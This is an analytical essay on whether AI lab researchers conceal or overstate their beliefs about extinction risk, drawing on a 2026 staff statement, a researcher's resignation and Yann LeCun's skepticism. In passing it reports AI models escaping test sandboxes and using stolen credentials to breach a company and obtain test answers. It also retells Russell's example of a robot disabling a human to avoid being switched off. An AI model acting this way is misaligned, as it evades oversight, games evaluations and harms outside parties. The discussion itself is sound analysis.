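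A researcher's threshold for speaking out is different from their credence. Two researchers could both give extinction a 30% chance, but one would say so alone and the other would want 80 colleagues to go first. Public opinion can therefore shift suddenly while private opinion barely moves. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the collapse of communism in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the people who brought it about. In a survey a year later, about three quarters of East Germans said it had taken them completely by surprise.

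The model's weakness as a guide to real events is that nobody can see thresholds in advance, and almost any sequence will fit some set of thresholds chosen afterwards. It explains how a hidden view could come out, but a burst of public statements does not prove that one existed.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and its anonymous signers

A joint statement makes it easier to speak because nobody has to go first. On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than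 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the statement.

Some signers hoped to correct the kind of misperception described above. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at labs in the US and China see that people at the other labs also think they need to slow down.

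A signature is weak evidence of how likely the signer thinks catastrophe is. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also at Anthropic, called what the industry is doing "insane and suicidal". All three could sign because the text does not mention extinction.

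Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this vagueness was deliberate and wise, since it let more people sign. Soares called it "softpedaling". The letter's opening says a better future is "not guaranteed", which he considered a very mild way to describe experts disagreeing over whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20% or above 90%. He was harsher about the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because he thought it treated AI as a good thing that needs only a little extra care.

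A copy of the list from that evening, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), contains 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The anonymous entries still show an employer. Roughly a third of Google's signers withheld their names, as did about a quarter of Anthropic's and fewer than a fifth of OpenAI's and Meta's.

At least 267 people supported the statement but would not put their names to it. Counting only the named signers would have missed nearly a quarter of the total. This is direct evidence that a list of public speakers can understate how many people agree with them.

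The anonymous share is poor evidence about why these signatories withheld their names. More than a hundred of them worked at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed and the company had endorsed the text, so they can hardly have feared that their employer would object. They may have disliked publicity, expected abuse online, or worried about future employers. The anonymous share is also not evidence about people who did not sign. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quoted, used staff numbers from LinkedIn to calculate that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. The rest may have disagreed, agreed but stayed silent, or not yet heard of the text.

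The list's later growth is modest evidence against there being many hidden supporters. From July 28, staff who had been waiting for others to sign could join a large group, but the thousand signatures already public did not prompt thousands of others to sign. The total reached 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026), and was a little over 1,300 in early September. Some people, however, may have seen no point in signing after the news had passed.

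### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, six weeks after the statement. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" by name. In posts on X, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

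He also in effect accused his colleagues of preference falsification. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted him as writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear privately.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares that would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", although he still held equity in OpenAI.

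His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant his warning. It is much weaker evidence for what he said about other people, because a sincere person can still misread his colleagues or generalize from a few conversations. He was careful to say that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, only that he feared the pressure to race would force it to.

Several well-placed people then spoke publicly:

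- Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his figure of over 10% for extinction within a decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.
- Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He was posting in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, noted.
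- Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.
- By September 10 Christiano had said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported.
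- On September 13 Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.
- Late that month Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". He was speaking in one of a set of videos that the nonprofit Palisade Research had collected from current and former lab employees, described in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

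Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13. Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which came with a similar warning, had drawn about 6 million views.

### Whether the replies revealed a hidden view

Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, and paddo, a technology blogger, agreed. A *preference cascade* is the kind of chain reaction Granovetter described, among people who had been falsifying their views. On this reading, Coxon spoke, his colleagues saw that it was safe to confirm what he had said, and a belief that had long been common inside the labs became public within days.

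Some of the evidence supports this. Three Anthropic employees backed Coxon's account almost at once, which would be odd if he had invented the private fear. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in Palisade's project, said it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct", which suggests he thinks the field has not always been direct.

But several of the people who spoke had never hidden their worry. Christiano published his list of probabilities in April 2023, and Amodei gave his range of 10 to 25% in a podcast interview the same year. Hubinger was lead author on a widely read 2019 paper about how AI systems might acquire goals that their developers did not intend. He, Marks and Nanda had signed the July statement by name. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that two days before Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist,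 Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Even Hubinger's number was not far from what ordinary researchers had said anonymously. In the 2022 ESPAI, the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% on a question about losing control of advanced AI.

This history rules out the strongest version of the cascade story, in which these people hid their worry from everyone. Coxon's narrower accusation could still hold, because a researcher can publish a probability on a specialist forum and still choose milder words for a newspaper. "AI could kill all humans" is blunter than anything in the July statement.

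Their beliefs may also have changed, because there was new evidence about AI. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to breach the company Hugging Face, where they obtained the answers to a test they were taking. Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorized actions during tests. Marks cited such escapes in his posts. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on evaluating AI capabilities for three years, wrote when he signed the July statement that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock". Axios reporters who had spent months talking with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI described them as "increasingly spooked". If that description is right, worry was growing, and the September statements can't only have revealed a worry that already existed.

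People might also have moved toward one another's views. Lichtenberg describes an *information cascade*, in which later observers set aside their own judgment and copy the crowd because so many others seem sure. These later speakers add very little evidence, whereas each new speaker in a preference cascade reveals a belief they already held, so ten speakers provide about ten pieces of evidence. Hubinger, Marks and Nanda study these systems for a living and probably did not adopt their opinions from others within two weeks, but staff who know less about alignment might have.

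People who disagreed also had less reason to post. If 200 of 1,000 lab researchers are very worried, and 5% of them post about it while 0.5% of the other 800 do, the public sees ten worried posts and four calm ones. Worried researchers then write 71% of the posts, though they are only 20% of the group. An Anthropic employee who thought Hubinger's figure absurd would have had to contradict a colleague in public to say so, in a week when sounding calm could seem complacent. An employee who kept quiet for that reason might also have been falsifying a preference, in the opposite direction.

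The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disagreed publicly. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), he considered the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, though he took other AI disasters seriously. He thought that Coxon was sincere and that a substantial group of frontier-lab employees held similar views, but he was not sure they were a majority. His estimate of the group's size carries some weight because he had no wish to make it look large.

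The number of views doesn't help us decide between these explanations. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lichtenberg points out that the public had already turned against the industry over its data centers, with 71% or more opposing one in their own area. Those facts help explain why so many people read the post, but neither is evidence of what researchers believed.

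The evidence best fits a mix of explanations. Serious worry was already common, and fairly well known, among people who work on AI safety. The summer's incidents probably deepened it, and Coxon's resignation then made it easier to express bluntly to a general audience. His colleagues give decent support to his claim that insiders soften their words for the press, but not to the further idea that most lab employees secretly share Hubinger's estimate.

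### Data that would separate the explanations

A survey could settle much of this by asking lab researchers what probability they give one precisely defined event, what they think the median answer among their colleagues will be, and what figure they would be willing to give under their own name. A gap between a person's first and third answers would indicate preference falsification. If the median first answer was 10% but people typically guessed 3%, that would be pluralistic ignorance, whereas a typical guess of 10% would mean that researchers already knew their colleagues' view.

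Repeating the survey with randomly chosen respondents would help distinguish between the explanations for September. They can all be partly true, but they imply different results.

| What to compare | If staff had hidden their views | If new evidence changed their minds | If mainly the worried posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous estimates before the summer and after September | Little change | A clear rise | Little change |
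| Earlier guesses about colleagues, against the truth | Too low | About right | About right |
| Randomly chosen staff, against those who posted | Similar | Similar | Much less worried |

The guesses need careful interpretation because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions. Psychologists have found this since the 1970s and call it the false consensus effect. Worried researchers may therefore guess too high and unworried ones too low, so the comparison has to use everyone's guesses. Employees would also have to trust that their employer could not trace their answers.

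Nobody can now run the survey that should have taken place before the summer of 2026. Asking people what they used to think is a poor substitute, since Kuran observed that after a revolution many former supporters of the old government claim they always opposed it. Dated records such as researchers' earlier forecasts or a lab's past anonymous staff polls would be better. The organizers of "Pacing the Frontier" could also ask their anonymous signers whether they would now give their names. If many who refused in July agreed after September, speaking openly had probably become less risky, whether or not their beliefs had changed.

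## Whether public warnings overstate what their authors believe

Coxon said that lab staff sound calmer in public than in private. Many critics of the September 2026 warnings suspected instead that people in AI exaggerate the danger because fear is useful to them. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX builds AI models, at first accused Coxon of taking part in a "psy op", or psychological operation. Musk soon changed his mind and more or less agreed that AI has a one-in-ten chance of causing human extinction.

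### What exaggeration might achieve

Some critics think the warnings advertise the product, because an AI system capable of killing everyone would presumably also be capable of commercial work such as accounting. The technology blogger Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that Anthropic already has a marketing department, called "existential risk". Quartz described Amodei's January 2026 essay on AI's dangers as partly a "positioning statement".

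Others think the warnings distract from harm AI is already doing. In March 2023 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made this case against an open letter that asked labs to pause, saying it left out worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power in a few companies.

A third charge is *regulatory capture*, getting rules written to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun has accused lab leaders of this since 2023. The venture capitalist Roger McNamee made the same charge in a September 2026 television interview that Legum quotes. McNamee said Anthropic and OpenAI were "in a panic mode" because cheap rivals had appeared just before their planned share sales. He thought they wanted the government to use safety as a reason to ban competing open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

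Researchers who give high estimates can also gain attention, grants and the respect of colleagues who admire such estimates. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport suspects that the labs' leaders and many of their staff follow a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology, and see themselves as something like prophets. He does not accuse them of lying. But in a group like that, someone who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might be tempted to say 20%.

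Each motive implies something different about who should warn, when, and what it should cost them.

| Supposed aim | Who should warn most | When | Cost to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise the product | People who sell AI | Before launches and share sales | None, if customers are impressed |
| Distract from present harms | Companies facing complaints about them | When a scandal breaks | Little |
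| Shut out rivals | Market leaders | When rivals catch up | Some regulation, which hurts rivals more |
| Win standing | Members of worried communities | Once those communities admire high estimates | Little inside the group, perhaps ridicule outside |

### Worried people with nothing to sell

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander called the first three charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He argued that experts with no company ties are just as concerned, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

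For the first point he cites the 2024 ESPAI, in which over half of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. He also cites Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, who are often called the godfathers of AI. Hinton and Bengio now campaign about the danger, while LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. LeCun has the most to sell but is the least alarmed, the reverse of what the marketing charge predicts, though three people are a very small sample.

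Alexander describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google for a decade before he left in 2023. Alexander's other examples include Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon, who all used to work at frontier labs. Kokotajlo risked a fortune and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, so money is a poor explanation for their warnings. They could still have gained in reputation, and they learned about AI risk in the same circles as their former colleagues.

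Some academics with no commercial motive sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A chief executive who gives the same figure may not believe it, but the figure alone is no reason to suspect a commercial motive.

### What Amodei said in 2013 and 2017

Alexander's second argument is that AI leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. His main example is Amodei, whose early record is detailed enough to check.

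In October 2013 Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, met with Yudkowsky and three others to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript. Amodei had no AI product to sell, and he took the subject seriously enough to argue about it at length. But he spent much of the conversation doubting MIRI's account of how AI would go wrong.

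Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, then covers the world in smiley faces instead once it is powerful enough. Amodei answered that a system able to make people smile would need a detailed model of what causes smiling, so it would be strange for its programmers to give it such a brittle goal. According to the participants' agreed summary, also from MIRI, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, found this kind of failure implausible. Amodei also suggested that many potentially world-ending AIs might misunderstand the world and fail before they became dangerous. He gave no probability of catastrophe and did not ask anyone to slow down.

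By July 2017 Dario Amodei was a safety researcher at OpenAI, then a nonprofit. In an interview, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human intelligence, could not destroy humanity. He called this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but severe outcome, and disagreed with people at MIRI who considered it the default. He thought there was maybe a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as AGI got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if there is never a fire. He also said he was not trying to slow AI progress and might be speeding it up a little.

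In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". According to Trent, Amodei also warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei's earlier statements differ from his current warnings. In the 2013 conversation, he showed an early interest in the subject and considerable doubt about the usual arguments. The 2017 interview is closer to what he says now, because he already thought extinction possible, worried about deliberate misuse and wanted labs to cooperate to avoid a race. But he was much less urgent then, and he has since reversed his view on slowing down.

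The best early evidence is for Amodei's wish for cooperation. Alexander quotes a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley suggested to executives that a coalition of labs might avert a catastrophic arms race and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Hedley made the proposal inside the company, where it could not have impressed customers, and at least one executive saw no commercial use for it.

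Amodei's growing alarm also follows from a view he held in 2017. *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, the blogger jefftk's (2017) notes on their talk that July, records him as thinking that if AGI took a long time, researchers would probably learn how to give AI complex goals before they needed to. If it came soon, from extending and scaling up existing methods, he thought the risk would be "much higher". Scaling has since driven much of AI's progress. Anyone who held that view in 2017 should have become more worried as this happened, whether or not they owned a company.

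Amodei has also kept some of his old disagreements. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he believed deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. One commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, complained that he had dismissed a carefully argued case for expecting ruthless, single-minded AI as a "hidden assumption". By June, he was writing that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind" the cyber risks that models already posed. An executive who wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to keep disputing the most frightening argument. The record fits a sincere but changing belief better than a fixed belief or a story invented for investors.

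### Executives who play the danger down

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely compared statements by the heads of the largest technology companies with those of the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had all said that AI could cause human extinction. Most of the bigger companies' leaders dismissed the idea or avoided it, though they should have joined in if talk of extinction helped sell AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that it was "more hysterical" than valid. Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk.

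Lovely also found that Altman and Amodei had begun to sound more optimistic as their companies grew. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, which counts against the claim that leading labs want regulation to protect them.

The comparison is good evidence that most of the industry did not consider fear a selling point. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, a young company competing against much larger ones. A reputation for taking danger seriously could have helped Anthropic recruit researchers and reassure cautious customers, even though it would not have helped Microsoft.

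### Testing the charges against September 2026

The timing fits the charge that the warnings are marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei published his essay. But the warnings also drove some people away. Newport read them as an admission that Anthropic was building a weapon of mass destruction, and he called a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products "a good start". Business customers may have reacted differently, and sales figures from those weeks would be better evidence than either side has offered.

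The charge of distraction fits Musk better than Amodei. According to Legum, Musk joined the calls for safety while his company xAI faced many lawsuits over its chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexual images of real people, including children. Anthropic, by contrast, drew attention to present harms. Trent notes that days before Amodei's essay, the company published a report on the use of its model Claude for fraud, surveillance and cyber operations.

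Altman said on September 11 that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of "everything happening" with safety. That delay is odd if, as McNamee's theory holds, the companies were raising the alarm to protect their share sales. Legum himself called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless", and rules that weak would not keep competitors out.

A slowdown could still help the leading company if it held every developer to the same limited rate of improvement, because the leader would stay in front. If only the leading labs had to slow down, their rivals would catch up. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said rules should go easier on smaller companies that are not at the frontier. That would protect a start-up, but not a large Chinese developer whose free models nearly match Claude. Whether the charge of regulatory capture holds therefore depends more on the details of a proposed law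 than on anyone's p(doom).

Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. That may be true, but sincere fear could have these effects just as easily as feigned fear.

### Sincere belief that also pays

Alexander's evidence counts against a plot, but a warning can be both sincere and profitable. Karpf (2026) was willing to grant in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's concern is genuine, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. He added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that Amodei was very concerned, yet "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

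Going ahead with the share sale is not good evidence of insincerity, because some people who fear AI conclude that they should build it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a plan that Alexander wants to keep as an option, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, with as long a lead as possible, and use the lead to make it safe. Under that plan, a company needs money because the danger is real. Buterin is very uncomfortable with this reasoning, but he does not treat it as a pretense. Amodei described a similar view in 2017, when he told Wiblin that OpenAI thought it had to be at the forefront of AI to work on safety.

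This would also explain the contrast Lovely found. People who already feared AI and thought they could handle it better than others had a special reason to start or join a frontier lab, so their worry came before their financial interest and helped create it.

That interest may then have shaped what they believe. A founder who justified her company by the danger of AI would find it awkward to decide that the danger was tiny, and at least as awkward to decide that disaster was nearly certain, since she could then hardly defend building the technology. Both pressures favor a middling estimate, high enough to justify special care but low enough to justify continuing. Amodei's 10 to 25% is in that range, but he may have reached it by following the arguments, and readers cannot tell which from the number.

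A warning can be sincere and still be inaccurate. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), a *Fortune* reporter complained that Coxon offered no documents or specific examples. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "fomenting fear" for the same reason. Both complaints are about his evidence for the danger, and he could have believed his warning without having any evidence.

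### How honest deference can raise estimates

People in a worried community can also arrive at high numbers by trusting one another, without anyone lying or learning anything new about AI. Suppose nine researchers each have an independent impression of 5%, and a tenth, whom they all admire, has one of 50%. The average is 9.5%. If each of the nine gives the admired colleague's view a weight of 30%, their all-things-considered view rises to 18.5% (0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50%), and the group's average rises to about 22%. If the nine later mistake 18.5% for their own independent impression and make the same adjustment again, they reach about 28%.

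Deference does not always raise the average. If all ten members gave everyone's opinion equal weight, they would settle on 9.5%. The average rises when people defer mainly to the most worried members, or when less worried members leave. Either could help explain why, as Marks said, senior lab staff are generally more worried, though senior staff may also know more.

The community of worried AI researchers is small, so its members' warnings are not fully independent. Amodei, Christiano, Steinhardt and Schulman all co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on how AI systems can misbehave. When several of them warn about AI ten years later, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

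Amodei's history shows that members of a group don't always adopt its views. He argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, rejected MIRI's pessimism in 2017 and still gives a much lower estimate than Yudkowsky does. A researcher who wanted the respect of machine learning colleagues in 2017 would also have done better to sound unworried. Amodei told Wiblin that machine learning researchers largely associated AI safety with fears of machines rising up against their creators, and that he had helped write the 2016 paper partly to correct this.

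## What researchers who say they are not worried may believe

Most researchers who say they are not worried are probably sincere, though some may be protecting their reputations. It is harder to tell how likely they think a catastrophe is, because "I'm not worried" describes a feeling that people with very different estimates can share.

### Beliefs behind "I'm not worried"

Suppose an interviewer asks six unworried researchers how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and then asks why they are calm.

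| Reason for calm | Answer for 2100 | What the researcher might add |
|---|---|---|
| It is practically impossible | Under 0.1% | "Machines have no wish to take over." |
| It is unlikely | 3% | "I don't lose sleep over 3%." |
| It is far off | 2% | "Over the next 300 years, maybe 20%." |
| People will solve the problem | 3% | "If nobody worked on safety, 40%." |
| Other harms matter more | 5% | "Surveillance is hurting people now." |
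| No considered view | "Maybe 5%?" | "Next week I might say 1%." |

Asking researchers directly for their estimates identifies the one who thinks catastrophe is practically impossible, but it barely separates the others. The differences among them matter to a government. For example, a researcher who expects people to solve the problem would want safety research to continue, because her estimate of a 3% chance of catastrophe depends on it.

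A 3% chance that everyone dies is also not small by the standards people apply to other dangers. At today's population, it is an expected loss of about 250 million lives. People can believe the risk is that high and still feel calm, as many do about nuclear war.

Researchers who say that other harms come first are ranking problems without giving a probability for any of them. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who puts the probability of extinction within 50 years above 10%, complained in *Munk AI debate* that people who call extinction risk a distraction assume the risk is tiny without showing that it is. He is right about the logic, though someone could also put present harms first because we know better how to reduce them.

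Many researchers who say they are not worried may have no considered view of the risk. Scientists often distrust long arguments about machines that nobody has built, and may never have decided how likely it is that those arguments are right.

### Yann LeCun's statements about the danger

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio. According to a profile, the World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*, he joined New York University in 2003, where he is still a professor, and Meta (then Facebook) in 2013. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs. His public statements about the size of the danger go back years:

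- **September 2019, Facebook.** He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people "dramatically overestimate" the threat of an accidental AI takeover.
- **April 2023, Meta.** He wrote online that the worst that could happen was that people would fail to make such AI safe and so would not deploy it. A commenter quoted this below Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*.
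- **June 2023, Meta.** He called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*.
- **Later in 2023, Meta.** He posted a comment that Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites as a p(doom) below 1%.
- **September 2026, AMI Labs.** He made the comparison with nuclear war that Axios reported.
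- **October 2026, AMI Labs.** He said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. On October 12 he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, as 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported.

The only entry with a number, "below 1%", fits well with "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", since someone who gives nuclear holocaust a 5% chance this century might give AI catastrophe 0.5%. But the campaign group PauseAI lists him as "less likely than an asteroid". An asteroid big enough to threaten extinction hits Earth very roughly once in 100 million years. That is about a one-in-a-million chance per century, 5,000 times lower than 0.5%.

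*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which takes its estimates from PauseAI's list, restates his view as "a confident 0%". Forlini's headline applies "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the article the phrase describes his reaction to AI agents escaping from test environments. His own words support an estimate below 1%, but not an estimate of zero.

LeCun's low estimate may also depend on people choosing not to build unsafe AI. In June 2023 he said, "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it". *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, an account of a public debate that month, summarized his position as "we will keep AI under control". A commenter on Mowshowitz's transcript pointed out that "we will be able to see the threat and we will stop" is a different claim from "there is no threat". If LeCun means the first, his estimate is partly a forecast of how companies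 and governments will behave. An interviewer could ask him how likely a catastrophe would be if they did not stop.

### His claims about methods and motives

Much of what LeCun says in public concerns large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. At a lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". According to PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?*, he had used almost the same words while at Meta to dismiss the idea that AI will grow powerful enough to threaten us.

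Even if LLMs are a dead end, some other method could still produce dangerous AI. LeCun is trying to build an alternative himself, using "world models" that predict the results of actions, and he said in 2023 that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people. By themselves, his doubts about LLMs are a reason to expect catastrophe later rather than never.

He told The Hub in June 2023 that LLMs would be "intrinsically unsafe" if scaling them up produced human-level intelligence, which he did not expect. He bet that more controllable systems would replace them within five years. He had a possible safe design, though he admitted that nobody had built it and "we don't know if it works". He concluded, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

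About a year and a half of that bet remains, and LLMs still dominate the industry. In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is large because much of AI research consists of writing software. Anyone who was calm in 2023 for LeCun's reasons now has grounds to be less calm. It would be useful to know whether his own estimate has risen.

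LeCun's remarks about other people's motives provide even less information about the probability of catastrophe. In May 2026 he advised the public to ignore AI executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "deluded" and that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". These accusations differ on whether executives believe their own warnings, since only delusion requires it. The danger could be large or small even if LeCun were right about every executive.

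### The skeptics' case and the reply to it

In 2019, LeCun and Zador mainly argued that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Humans have both because they evolved in groups where status helped them reproduce. Orangutans are intelligent too, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. AI systems did not evolve, so they need not have a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

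The usual reply is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun and Zador in an online exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He imagined a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A nearby human might switch it off, but the robot can press a button that disables the human first. If the chance of being switched off is p, leaving the human alone gives the robot a 1 − p chance of delivering the coffee. Pressing the button makes delivery certain, so even a robot with no survival instinct does best by pressing it whenever p is above zero.

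LeCun answered that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would foolishly give them no safeguards. He said builders could put safeguards in the machine's objective, add more when problems appeared, and build specialized machines to stop any that went wrong. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they fight back. In Russell's example, this amounts to adding a penalty for pressing the button, so the robot should press it only if the benefit is larger than the penalty.

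Russell pointed out that Facebook had once maximized clicks, which was the wrong objective for a very powerful system. LeCun found the same history reassuring, because Facebook had noticed the problem and changed the objective. They disagreed mainly about whether people would get the chance to correct a machine much more capable than themselves. Bengio, who was moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of solving the problem while Russell was not. The figure was Bengio's own, but if it was about right, part of the disagreement was about how much risk is acceptable.

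LeCun has given broadly the same reasons for seven years, under two employers, which suggests that he means them. The escapes of 2026 somewhat weakened one of them. He told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He may well be right, but in 2019 he had relied on builders being too sensible to leave out safeguards, and he now says that many labs don't understand basic cybersecurity. He could reply that labs will learn from minor mistakes, as aircraft makers did, before their systems become dangerous.

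### Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

LeCun knows the worried side's arguments and rejects them, but Field's 2025 survey suggests that many other researchers have barely encountered them. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the study. Field warns that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

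Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters:

- People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated catastrophic risks.
- People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted more caution.

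In Field's survey, about 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the detailed results), yet 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These shares add up to at least 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. They evidently thought the risks were overstated but not negligible. The survey also found that 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, which is a claim about timing.

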